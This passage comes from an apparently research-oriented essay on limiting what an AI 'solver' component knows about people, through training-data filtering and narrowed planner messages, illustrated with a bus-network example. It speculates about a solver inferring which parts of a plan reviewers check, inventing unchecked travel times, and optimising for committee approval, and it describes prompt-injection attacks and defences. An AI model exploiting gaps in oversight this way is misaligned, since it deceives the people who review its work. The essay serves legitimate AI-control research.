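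Inferring a goal doesn't always require knowledge of people, however. Shah and colleagues' robot used no language model or text about humans. It needed only a description of its world and the assumption that Alice was roughly rational. An older field, plan recognition or goal recognition, works in a similar way. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) describes it as planning in reverse, because the program starts from someone's actions and looks for the goal that explains them.

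Their simplest example is a building with lettered rooms. An agent starts in room A and is heading for C, I or K. The program receives a record of two of the agent's moves, from A to B and, later, from F to G. It finds the shortest route to each possible destination, then the shortest route that includes both observed moves. If the two are equally long, that destination fits the evidence. Rooms I and K pass this test and C does not. The program has the floor plan, the three possible destinations and the rule that the agent takes the shortest route, but no information about who the agent is.

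In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) compared a program of this kind with several language models on puzzles such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each puzzle listed about 14 possible goals on average. The program calculated what share of the steps required for each goal had already happened, then picked the goal with the highest share. When it saw every action, its answer included the true goal in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. When they saw only a tenth of the actions, the program scored 44.8 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 47.3 per cent. GPT-5.4's small lead there is misleading, because it named 4.6 goals per puzzle on average and the program only 1.3.

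A purely technical system can therefore recognise technical goals very well once it has seen enough, if someone gives it a list of goals to choose from. A solver would have to come up with its own list. It might work out that a series of requests all concern keeping small boxes cold on the way to certain villages. But without models of humans, it may lack the concepts it would need to infer that a health agency with a budget and a deadline is behind them.

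There is also a theoretical limit on what anyone can infer from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a combination of preferences and a way of acting on them. Different combinations can produce exactly the same behaviour. If Alice never breaks a vase, she may want the vases intact and act sensibly, want them broken and be consistently terrible at getting what she wants, or have no preferences and just follow habits. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the absurd ones are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. An observer therefore has to make some assumption about how people pursue their goals, and it can't learn that assumption by watching them.

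This result is less reassuring for the developers of a solver than it may seem. The assumption that people are roughly rational was enough for Shah and colleagues' robot, and a system built to find good solutions might make it without knowing anything else about people. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also shows only that an observer that can perfectly predict a person's behaviour still can't be sure what the person wants. A solver that aimed to get a bus plan approved would only need to predict how people would respond, which it could learn to do from comments on its drafts.

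## Can a component trained without such knowledge use what it is sent?

The language models that guessed users' goals from tool calls had already learned about people in training. A solver trained without that knowledge might infer less from the same messages. The closest experiments removed a technical subject from a model's training text, then checked what the model could do when the subject came up in a prompt.

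### A model that never read about one subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch without text on a part of biology connected with biological weapons. They trained each model, which had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 550 billion tokens. They wanted to prevent misuse of models that anyone can download and modify. A solver's developers have a different worry, but they also need to know whether a model trained without a subject stays ignorant of it.

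The filter first searched every document for 6,178 specialist terms. About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training text. The researchers tried the filter with and without a second stage, in which a small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to delete. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training did, but it made many mistakes. It deleted a Wikipedia article about a 2020 basketball tournament, probably because the article mentions the Covid-19 pandemic.

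Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. On the standard test for this subject, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options together and measured the probability it gave each one separately.

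| Filter | Multiple choice | Options judged separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Search terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Search terms, with the classifier added in the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on both biology tests. The filtered models scored at or barely above that level when they had to judge each option separately. In multiple choice, they kept about half of their advantage over guessing, perhaps because they had learned tricks for choosing between options. Their average score on four other tests, used to measure general ability, hardly changed.

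### The same questions with the answer in the prompt

The researchers then took 1,000 abstracts (summaries) of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Every model took the test both closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

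EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, reports in a shorter account, *Deep Ignorance*, that the filtered model scored almost at chance closed-book. Open-book, with the relevant text provided, the model could use facts that filtering had removed, and it scored only slightly below the unfiltered model. EleutherAI suggests the best results may need both stored knowledge and the text.

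A model's ability to use knowledge from its prompt that was missing from its training matters more for a solver than for misuse. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find dangerous text and paste it into a prompt could read it themselves, so the model adds little. In a pipeline, the planner routinely sends the solver the missing knowledge, so no attack is needed.

The researchers also see an advantage in the result, since a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. A solver's developers could likewise decide for each job which facts about people it receives. But they would have to control what the planner sends, and the privacy benchmarks suggest that planners send far more than a task needs.

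One safeguard, circuit breaking, did work against the open-book test. It is extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking failed to answer the questions even with the abstract in the prompt. However, further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid the safeguard, and no model withstood retraining on the subject followed by an open-book test. Circuit breaking would also suit the bus-line solver poorly, because the solver has to keep working when it reads about passengers.

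### Training the subject back in

Filtering was more resistant to retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers from the missing field. The models improved but still had noticeably less knowledge of it than the unfiltered one. Training on Wikipedia articles did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports similar results for medicine, using models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Its filter removes single words and phrases, so a document about farming can stay in the training text without its one sentence on vaccines. The most effective version replaced each medical token with a placeholder. An unfiltered model could match the largest model filtered this way on medical text with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When the researchers deleted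 whole documents instead, the figure was a thirtieth. The largest filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text to relearn medicine as a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training.

When asked a medical question, these models repeated its medical terms but almost always used them wrongly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Having a term in the prompt was little help to a model that had never learned what it meant.

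A simple classifier could still use the filtered models' internal activity to tell medical tokens from others, almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model. The models trained with placeholders also learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model. Developers might use this to make a solver send back any message about people. But it also suggests that a solver could come to recognise a subject it doesn't understand.

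Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to solve a problem that affects every filter, which is that some of the unwanted text gets through. Their method keeps all the text and controls where the model stores what it learns. They reserved a small share of a model's parameters for biology and trained the model on English Wikipedia:

1. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters.
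2. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
3. The remaining articles could change any parameter.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

The finished model was worse at biology than models trained with either of two ordinary filters. It needed about 5 per cent more computing power to reach the same general ability as a normal model. Unlabelled text did less harm than it would with a filter, because the model tended to store what it learned from that text in the reserved parameters anyway. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from them as a normal model would from about 1 million.

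Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same number as with the stricter of the two filters. A model whose knowledge of biology the researchers had suppressed after training needed only 13 million. Shilov and colleagues did not test whether their model could use biological information given in a prompt, but they expect it could, as O'Brien's models did.

Their method can produce two models from one training run, because developers can keep a copy from before the last step. They could use the complete copy as the planner and the reduced one as the solver, but the two would share nearly all their parameters. That would make subliminal learning more likely if the developers later trained the solver on the planner's messages.

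### Facts, skills and knowledge that builds up

A planner's messages could give a solver a stated fact, a skill, or knowledge that accumulates over many jobs. The experiments provide much more evidence about facts than about the other two.

The open-book test directly measures whether a model can use facts it is given, and the filtered models passed it. Any model, filtered or not, would learn from the bus-line message that Helen Marsh checks the total cost. Filtering the training text could not have prevented this, because a city planning officer is unlikely to appear in that text. The same is true of the committee's vote and the mayor's request, so filtered training does little to keep a solver from learning the facts about oversight that it least needs.

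However, the open-book questions were easy by design, because the model only had to find the answer in the abstract. A solver that reads about Marsh's check can report what she checks. But to conclude that it could get away with invented travel times, it would also have to understand that people tend not to notice errors in things they don't check.

That understanding is closer to a skill, like predicting how the committee will react to a plan it hasn't seen. None of these experiments tested whether a prompt can teach a filtered model to predict people, but a few results are relevant.

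*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites an older finding about GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its developers trained it on English documents, some of which contained a phrase or two of French, and with the right prompt the model could use basic French. This is sometimes a good reason to doubt filtering, since a few scraps of text were enough to teach part of a language. But the model learned its French in training and the prompt only brought it out, so the finding doesn't show that a model with no French could learn it from a prompt.

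O'Brien and colleagues also put 16 sample questions with answers in the prompt before asking about other facts from the missing field. The samples did little to help the filtered models when they had to judge each option separately. Examples from a subject apparently don't teach a model the rest of it.

Filtering may work less well against behaviour that depends on style. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. When given examples of an AI complying with harmful requests, the model complied with such requests more readily than an unfiltered model did. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but fails for tendencies that need no such knowledge. Predicting people fits neither description well, because it requires knowledge that comes from nearly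 everything people write.

Knowledge can also build up over many jobs, through later training or memory. The retraining experiments seem reassuring about later training. If the planner's messages for one job came to 3,000 tokens, a solver would need about 100,000 jobs to read as much as O'Brien's models did in retraining, and those models still hadn't caught up.

But a solver could become dangerous without learning a whole science, since one committee's likes and dislikes might fit on a page. O'Brien and colleagues also think an attacker would have trouble getting good training material, because the papers and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble. The solver's developers would get the equivalent free, because the planner writes about the committee whenever it reports a decision.

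Memory may be the easier route. O'Brien's models answered single questions and kept no notes between them, so the experiment did not test memory directly. But suppose a solver keeps a file with the line "7 of the last 8 plans with a transfer at Market Square were rejected". When it next reads the file, this is a stated fact in its prompt, which filtered models can use. The solver has learned something about the committee over eight jobs without further training or much insight into people.

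### A message needs a reader

These results support two readings. The pessimistic one is that filtering removes the knowledge a model has stored but leaves it able to use information it is sent, so every tool call can restore some of the knowledge the developers removed. The open-book test is good evidence for this reading.

On the optimistic reading, a message informs only a component that can interpret it. AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, can't use the fact that a committee votes on 6 May. A solver that accepts only numbers or sequences may learn nothing about people from them, even if a language model could infer a great deal from the same input. The models that wrote nonsense about bone cysts also give this reading some support.

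Which interpretation applies probably depends on how much the solver can still understand. O'Brien's filtered models lacked one part of biology but kept everything else, including English, general science and practice at answering exam questions, so a short abstract was enough to fill the gap. A solver that had never read about people would be missing much more, and a single sentence about the committee might mean little to it. But a model that reads English fluently has almost certainly learned it from text about people. Developers may therefore have to choose between a solver that understands written instructions and one that knows nothing about people.

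Even a solver that reads only numbers is not completely safe. If the planner returns a score for each design and that score includes the committee's verdict, the solver can learn which designs score well without having any concept of a committee. It would then be optimizing for the committee's approval, which is the problem Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

### Taking people out of the training text

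All three studies removed a technical subject or a language, which is much easier than removing knowledge of people. The search terms in O'Brien's filter were useful because they rarely appear outside the subject. No such list exists for people, who appear wherever somebody wants, promises, hides or regrets something. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the Wikipedia text in Shilov's experiment. The same classification sorts articles into four groups (culture, geography, history and society, and science and technology), and a filter for people would have to delete most of at least two of them, as well as deal with the scientists' biographies in the fourth.

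*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested filters that removed up to half of all tokens. The more they removed, the worse the models became at everything, although larger models were less affected. The paper also found that even a small rise in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Labelling would be a serious problem here, because it's often unclear whether a passage is about people, as with the weight limit for the vaccine container.

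A narrower filter seems more practical. The same paper proposes removing text about how researchers test and monitor AI systems, to make models less able to scheme against them. That subject has its own vocabulary and a fairly small literature, much like the biology in O'Brien's experiment. The authors expect their results to carry over, but they didn't test this.

Precise knowledge that comes from a few documents is the easiest kind to filter out, but also the easiest to put back, since the solver can learn from one sentence in a system prompt that somebody monitors its work. A general sense of how people think is much harder to convey in a message, but also much harder to remove from the training text. Filtering and control over messages therefore can't easily replace each other, and a developer who wants an ignorant solver would probably need both.

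The models in these studies were also small and fairly weak. O'Brien's unfiltered model got fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions right, and Shilov's largest had only 254 million parameters. Filtering became more effective as the models in the medical experiments grew, but the authors warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a missing skill from a few examples in its prompt. A planner that passes on the committee's comments after every draft would supply such examples.

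## How can the messages be stripped or narrowed?

If filtered training can't stop a solver from using what it reads, its developers have to control what reaches it. They could ask the planner to share less, or go as far as sending the solver only numbers. Most of the methods come from research on privacy or on prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email so that an agent will follow them. Neither kind of research was designed to keep a component ignorant of people, so a method can work well for its original purpose and still let strategic knowledge through.

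### Asking the planner to share less

The easiest method is to tell the planner, in its prompt, to protect privacy. Such instructions reduced leaks in several of the benchmarks but never came close to stopping them. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, by Sunday Ogundoyin and Muhammad Ikram, cites two similar results. In one, leakage in negotiations between agents reached 56 per cent despite explicit instructions not to disclose. In the other, models correctly identified sensitive content 98 per cent of the time but still leaked it in about a third of interactions.

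An instruction also depends on the planner knowing what the solver can do without. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) tested this kind of judgement in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*. They first used trial and error to find how much personal detail a prompt could lose before the answer got worse. A program could keep each detail, delete it, or replace it with something vaguer, such as "a city in the U.S." for New York. It started from the version with the most deleted and restored details step by step, trying more private versions first. After putting any missing names back into each answer, it compared the result with the answer to the full prompt and stopped when the two were equally good.

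In prompts that people had typed into chatbots, GPT-5 did not need 85.7 per cent of the details and needed only 5.7 per cent unchanged. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, needed 69.7 per cent unchanged. The researchers then asked models to choose what to delete in one pass, without the search. The models mostly revealed more than GPT-5 needed, often because they made details vaguer when they could have deleted them.

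A developer could run this search for each type of job instead of trusting the planner's judgement. The search compares each answer with the answer to the full prompt, so the developer would need a throwaway copy of the solver that keeps no memory of that prompt. The results may also be too optimistic for a solver, because GPT-5 can perhaps fill some gaps with what it knows about people, which a solver can't do. The search covered only personal details such as names, places and employers, not facts about how a committee works.

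### Deleting what a detector finds

With redaction, software between the planner and the solver looks for protected items in each message and replaces them with a label. This is what the bus-line request might look like after a filter for names, dates, places and organisations:

```
Lay out bus lines for the 12 stops in the table. Give each line as an
ordered list of stops, with the number of buses per hour.
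```

Budget: 9.6 million euros a year, at 100 euros per bus-hour.

We need the plan by [DATE]. The [ORGANISATION] votes on [DATE] and the city election is on [DATE]. If the vote is delayed, the next council will probably start from scratch.

The [ORGANISATION] has asked us to keep a direct bus from [PLACE] to [PLACE]. [NAME] in the [ORGANISATION] will check the total cost and make sure every stop has a bus.

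Attached: driving_times.csv, [FILE]

[Trip table, with the stop names removed]
```

The filtered message no longer specifies which two stops need a direct bus, but it still reveals that somebody votes on the plan, that an election could undo it, and what the person checking it will look at. A stricter filter could delete those details too, but would probably also delete more of what the solver needs. Even AgentLeak's fairly careful filter lowered task success by 4.7 percentage points.

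### A filter that decides by recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram tested a filter that considers who will read the message. They first measured how the connections between agents affect leaks, using 485 scenarios from AgentLeak. Each scenario had a protected fact and a policy on which agents could receive it. They ran every scenario with six arrangements of agents, and never authorised the agents they added to the original two.

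The share of scenarios with a leak of any kind hardly changed, staying between 60.6 and 62.8 per cent. But the arrangement strongly affected whether the fact reached one of the added agents:

| Arrangement | Scenarios in which the fact reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 0% (there are no added agents) |
| Coordinator and six workers | 34.4–38.6% |
| Four, seven or ten agents, all connected | 43.1–47.8% |
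| Seven agents in a hierarchy | 49.9–52.2% |

These figures are for Qwen3-32B. With other models, the rates for the larger arrangements ranged from about 9 per cent (Gemini-3.7-Flash) to 66 per cent (GPT-5-mini), and the hierarchy was not always the worst. The safest conclusion is that each added agent is another place where a fact can end up.

Putting an agent between the planner and the solver may help, depending on the framework. In the hierarchy built with AutoGen, the fact reached an added agent in 34.0 per cent of runs when an added agent was in direct contact with the agent that held the fact, and in 2.8 per cent when the fact had to pass through other agents first. LangGraph showed no such drop, probably because its agents share stored information.

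Agents also passed on some kinds of facts much more often than others. In the hierarchy, Gemini-3.7-Flash passed on identifiers such as phone and account numbers in at most 3.7 per cent of cases, but confidential strategy in 27.6 per cent and internal notes in 36.4 per cent. When one agent asked another to confirm a guess, the reply disclosed the fact 25.9 per cent of the time, compared with at most 2.7 per cent in other kinds of exchange. A solver that can question its planner might therefore learn a lot by guessing.

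The filter, called RECONS, works in three steps:

1. It looks for protected facts with pattern matching, a program that recognises names and similar items, and a language model that can spot paraphrases.
2. It checks whether the recipient may have each fact. Where it can't identify the recipient, as with tool arguments, it uses a fixed list of permitted fields.
3. It lets authorised facts through and disguises, rewrites or deletes the rest.

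The researchers tested it on 405 scenarios they had not used in development, containing 34,884 occurrences of protected facts.

| Filter | Unauthorised disclosures remaining | Authorised disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0% |
| Presidio, a standard redaction tool | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Redaction of everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted fields | 29.81% | 100% |

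RECONS removed about as much as blanket redaction while keeping far more of what the recipients were supposed to get. However, the figures for authorised disclosures come from only 303 cases in 10 scenarios. The 0 per cent for no filter is also odd, since a system without a filter should keep everything. In the last row, a fixed list did almost as well on leaks and kept every authorised fact, so checking the recipient made little difference here. A fixed list may be enough for a solver, whose developers always know who the recipient is.

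Of the 10,116 disclosures that remained, 9,657, or 95.5 per cent, were facts that the detector had never flagged. In another 452 cases, the filter could not identify the recipient. Facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as a legal strategy, got through 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 23.3 per cent for identifiers and 17.6 per cent for names and addresses. Tool arguments had the highest disclosure rate of any channel, at 43.9 per cent. The facts about oversight in the bus-line request are sensitive because of their meaning and reach the solver as tool arguments, so this filter would be least effective on them.

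Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked whether a reader could work out a protected fact from messages that did not disclose it, and found no confirmed case among 179,098. MosaicLeaks found many such cases, but its designers built the tasks to encourage them. Neither result settles how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Stand-ins for names and numbers

Instead of deleting an item, a filter can replace it with a realistic substitute. Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Prϵϵmpt*, do this in two ways. If only the format of an item matters, as with a name or a credit card number, they use format-preserving encryption. This turns a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number, and anyone with the key can reverse it. If the value itself matters, as with an age or a salary, they add random noise. The probability that a true value x becomes the value i is proportional to:

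```
e^(−ε × |x − i| / 2)
```

Values near the true one are therefore the most likely, and a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

Realistic substitutes were much easier for a model to work with than scrambled ones. In a test of fact retrieval, GPT-4 answered all 31 questions when the filter used format-preserving encryption, but only 71 per cent when it used ordinary encryption, which produces strings of random characters. Adding noise reduced accuracy more. On questions about company finances, GPT-4o's median error was 40 per cent with more noise (ε = 0.1) and 2.4 per cent with less (ε = 2).

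Adding noise would work poorly for many engineering tasks. Suppose a filter added noise to the vaccine container's 12-kilogram limit, with ε = 1 and values in whole kilograms. The solver would receive the true limit about a quarter of the time and a limit within 2 kilograms of it about 72 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the solver might design a container too heavy to carry.

Substitutes can also break the links between items. If a filter replaces Paris and France separately in "Paris is the capital of France", the sentence will probably become false. Preempt keeps such links only if someone lists them in advance. Like redaction, it depends on detecting the sensitive items, and it leaves information that comes from the wording of a whole message to future work.

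For a solver, that omission matters more. If Preempt changes "Helen Marsh" to "Joan Clark", the solver still learns that one person checks the cost and whether every stop has a bus. Preempt also gives a name the same substitute whenever it uses the same key, so over several jobs a solver with memory could learn what "Joan Clark" tends to miss without finding out who she is. Using a new key for each job would make that harder.

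### Vaguer wording

A filter can also rewrite a message in more general terms. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes one for assistants that deal with other companies' agents. Before the assistant sees its user's data, a separate model makes the data less specific. A home address becomes "departing from the Paris area", and a list of medicines might become "has a food allergy". The model follows written rules for each type of task, which another model wrote from example conversations. It never sees the outside agent's messages, so that agent can't persuade it to reveal more.

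The researchers tested this filter against outside agents that tried to extract private facts. When GPT-5 planned a trip, these attempts succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time without protection and 29.3 per cent with the vaguer data. Ratings of the travel plans rose slightly with the filter.

A vaguer detail is easier to recover than a deleted one, however. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, other models recovered 6 to 15 per cent of the details that the program had made vaguer, depending on the dataset, and 3 to 8 per cent of those it had deleted. RECONS sometimes failed to find a safe rewording. When it changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "a pending legal matter", its own detector still counted the result as a disclosure.

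Strategic knowledge is harder to hide this way because it is often already general. "A reviewer will check parts of the plan" is vaguer than the sentence about Marsh, but a solver that reads it still learns that nobody will check the rest.

### Fields with fixed options

These methods all try to remove things from free text. Another approach is to decide in advance what a message can contain. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) divide an agent in two. A quarantined part reads text from outsiders but can't act. It can send only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to a privileged part, which acts without ever seeing the text.

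One of their agents repairs software. The quarantined part reads a bug report and passes on the type of bug, chosen from a list, along with the numbers of the suspicious files and lines. Another agent shops online and receives each customer review as two scores from 0 to 10. No malicious instructions got through in the three applications they tested.

Abdelnabi and colleagues use a similar format for messages from outside agents. A model converts each message into a fixed set of fields, such as "price_per_night", and ordinary software discards anything that doesn't fit. Hotel names become labels like "hotel_3". Combining this format with the vaguer data lowered the success rate of attempts to extract private facts from GPT-5 to 7.8 per cent in travel planning, and to an average of 10.2 per cent across travel, insurance and property.

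Some formats are narrower still. In an example from *L3M* (2026), a model reads a suspicious web page and can reply only "yes", "no" or "unclear", so each reply carries at most 1.6 bits. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), an agent writes a question about hidden text and chooses the type of answer, such as a date or a number. A solver could question its planner in the same way, but its developers would have to limit the number of questions, because the information in even one-bit answers adds up.

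The bus-line request might look like this as typed fields:

```
Tool: design_bus_lines

number_of_stops:    12
buses_available:    16
serve_every_stop:   true
direct_lines:       11, 2
objective:          shortest_total_travel_time
trips:              [12 × 12 whole numbers]
driving_minutes:    [12 × 12 whole numbers]
```

The message no longer mentions the committee, the election or Marsh because it has no fields for them. It doesn't mention money either, because the planner has converted the budget, which pays for 96,000 bus-hours a year, into 16 buses running 16 hours a day. The direct bus from Riverside to City Hall is now represented by a pair of numbers.

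Typed fields were mainly meant to keep out instructions, which is easier than keeping out knowledge. A whole-number field can block an instruction to delete a file and still reveal the date of an election. The format limits how much information a message can carry, but not what the information is about. A field called "committee_approved" carries only one bit, but the solver's developers would especially want to withhold that bit. So someone who understands the danger has to choose the fields, though they can do it once per tool instead of checking every message.

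### Labels, and data the component never sees

Information-flow labels keep track of where data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES that attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source. The confidentiality label records who may read it. When a program combines two pieces of data, only those who may read both can read the result:

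```
trip table:              {planner, solver}
committee minutes:       {planner}
a summary of both:       {planner}
```

Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a set of rules. If a rule restricts data to permitted readers, the software will stop the planner from sending the summary to the solver.

These labels cause a problem for a planner that knows its users well. FIDES can't determine which inputs influenced a model's output, so it gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read. After reading the minutes, the planner couldn't send the solver anything it had written, not even the number 12. To address this, FIDES includes an answer's type in its label, so the rules can allow a true-or-false value, which carries at most one bit, and still block free text. But the developer then has to use typed fields again and decide which ones to allow.

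FIDES avoids much of this trouble by hiding data from the planner. When a tool returns emails from strangers, the planner receives only a name such as "#read_emails_0". The planner can pass this name to another tool, and the software fills in the emails when it makes the call. CaMeL, another system, also works with data that its planner never reads. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both to the "Dual LLM" pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted version of Python, and software then checks each tool call against rules about where its data came from.

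Both systems were built to stop malicious instructions, not oversharing. In a standard test with 97 ordinary tasks, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on, by the researchers' own count. But FIDES completed fewer of the tasks. With GPT-4o, it completed between 41 and 59 per cent across four settings, compared with 70 to 99 per cent for the unprotected agent. A stronger model, o1, used the hidden data better and raised FIDES's lowest result from 41 to 68 per cent.

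FIDES withholds information from the planner. To restrict the solver instead, the developer would have to reverse the roles. The solver could write a program that lays out bus lines for any trip table, and ordinary software could run it on the real table, which the solver would never see, and return the lines to the planner. The solver could test its program on invented cities, much as Kumar and Garrabrant's engineers first ran their AGI on fake data. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same steps work whatever the data contain, and writing a general program comes close to that.

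This stops working when the program gives a poor result on the real table and the solver needs to find out why. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that systems that make their whole plan before seeing any untrusted data are similarly less suited to long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent has to keep looking at results and changing its approach. Each error message or score the solver receives also reveals something about the hidden table.

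Labels also don't cover what a reader can infer from the pattern of calls. If the planner asks for a cheaper version of the same program three times in one afternoon, the solver can guess that somebody objected to the cost, even if every label is correct. Noninterference would rule out such inferences, but Costa and colleagues decided it was too restrictive to be practical.

### A numbered graph with weights

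The narrowest option is a formal language, in which fixed rules determine what counts as a valid message. Python is too broad for this purpose, since a program can contain comments and variable names like "mayors_route". The bus problem needs only numbers and a few mathematical symbols:

```
Nodes 1 to 12.
t(i,j) = weight of the edge from i to j   [12 × 12 numbers]
d(i,j) = demand from i to j, below

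Choose paths P1, P2, ... and frequencies f1, f2, ... to minimise
    sum over all i, j of  d(i,j) × T(i,j)

T(i,j) = smallest possible sum of edge weights from i to j along the
         chosen paths, plus 1/(2 × f_k) for each path P_k used

Conditions:
    sum over all k of  f_k × 2 × length(P_k)  ≤  16
    every node is on at least one path
    at least one path contains both 2 and 3

       1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8    9   10   11   12
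 1     -    0    1   11    2    9    0   19    1    7    1    4
 2     3    -   31    1    4   44    2    0   16    1   14   12
 3     2    2    -    2    3   12    1    1    6    2    5    8
 4    38    3   48    -   18  110   42    4   35    6   30   40
 5     2    1    2    4    -    6    1    6    3    3    2    4
 6    40    4   85    8   20    -   10    5   90    6   45   60
 7     1    1    2    2    1    3    -    3    2    2    2    3
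 8    88    9   12    6   34   70   55    -   14    5   52   38
 9     2    2    4    3    4   10    1    2    -    2    5    9
10    31    2   36    5   15   95   38    4   28    -   26   34
11     1    3    3   14    2   18    1   22    4   12    -    6
12     6    2   14    3    5   15    3    2   12    3    8    -
```

The paths are bus lines and the edge weights are driving times in hours. The number 16 is still the number of buses, but the message doesn't label it that way.

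The stops are also in a new, random order. Twelve stops can be ordered in 12!, or 479,001,600, ways, so the shuffle hides log2(12!), or about 29 bits, of information about which stop is which. Ordinary software should do the shuffling, because a planner that chose the order could use it to send the solver about 29 bits of other information.

The table can carry far more than that, up to 924 bits, because it has 132 entries and each needs at most 7 bits. A reader who knows about morning rush hours can still tell which nodes are residential areas. Anyone with another copy of the table could undo the shuffle completely, since each stop has its own pattern of counts. The driving times might also match only one city on a map. The mayor's request is still visible too, as an odd condition about nodes 2 and 3 that the passenger numbers don't explain.

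The developer could round the counts to the nearest five, which would erase the 15 journeys by single passengers and probably wouldn't change the best lines much. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues warn that it is hard to say how much privacy this kind of rounding provides. The broad pattern has to stay, because a solver that lays out the lines itself needs data on where people travel.

The three versions of the request compare as follows:

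| Kind of content | Redacted text | Typed fields | Numbered graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | A person who checks the plan; 15 single journeys | 15 single journeys | 15 single journeys |
| Institutions | A vote, an election, a council that may start again | None stated | None stated |
| Goals | Bus lines within a budget, approved in time | Short travel times with 16 buses; one direct line | A small weighted sum; one odd condition |
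| Oversight | What the checker looks at | None stated | None stated |
| Human behaviour | Trips between bus stops | Trips between bus stops | Flows between numbered points |

Typed fields already remove every stated fact about institutions and oversight, and the graph mainly adds protection by hiding that the problem is about buses. Both methods hide less once the planner starts sending comments on drafts. The planner could turn "The committee won't accept a transfer at Market Square" into a new condition that no passenger may change paths at node 12. That hides the committee, but if the planner keeps the same numbering, such conditions will together still reveal what the committee approves.

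## How much context does a component need to do useful work?

A solver can lay out bus lines from the numbered graph without knowing that they are bus lines, because the planner has already decided what makes a network good. Many tasks are harder to summarise, and a solver that receives too little context may solve the wrong problem. Its developers will then be tempted to send it the facts about people they had meant to withhold.

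### Picking one behaviour out of many

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the vase experiment, replied to Kumar and Garrabrant that avoiding human models necessarily makes AI systems perform much worse. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain, so the most useful system gets as many bits as possible, interprets them correctly, and acts sensibly where it is still unsure. But a system with that much information understands people well enough to model them, which brings back the dangers Kumar and Garrabrant described. Shah compares Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as it was in 2019 with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

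Suppose there are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible designs for the vaccine container. The weight limit leaves a quarter of them, so it provides 2 bits of information. The temperature requirement leaves one in 64 of those, so it provides another 6 bits. The solver can now choose among 4,096 designs, but perhaps only 64 of them would suit the health agency. The rest have lids that need two strong hands, or parts that nobody in the villages can replace. The solver lacks the 6 bits that would rule these out, so if it picks at random, it has a 1 in 64 chance of picking a suitable design.

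A solver with information about people might supply those bits itself. Otherwise, the planner can add any requirements it identifies, such as a maximum force for opening the lid. It can also request many designs and choose among them without revealing its choice to the solver. With 64 random designs, the chance that at least one is suitable is about 63 per cent. Each further missing bit doubles the number of designs the solver must produce. This method also favours designs that the planner rates highly, which is a small version of the outer-loop optimisation that Kumar and Garrabrant warned about.

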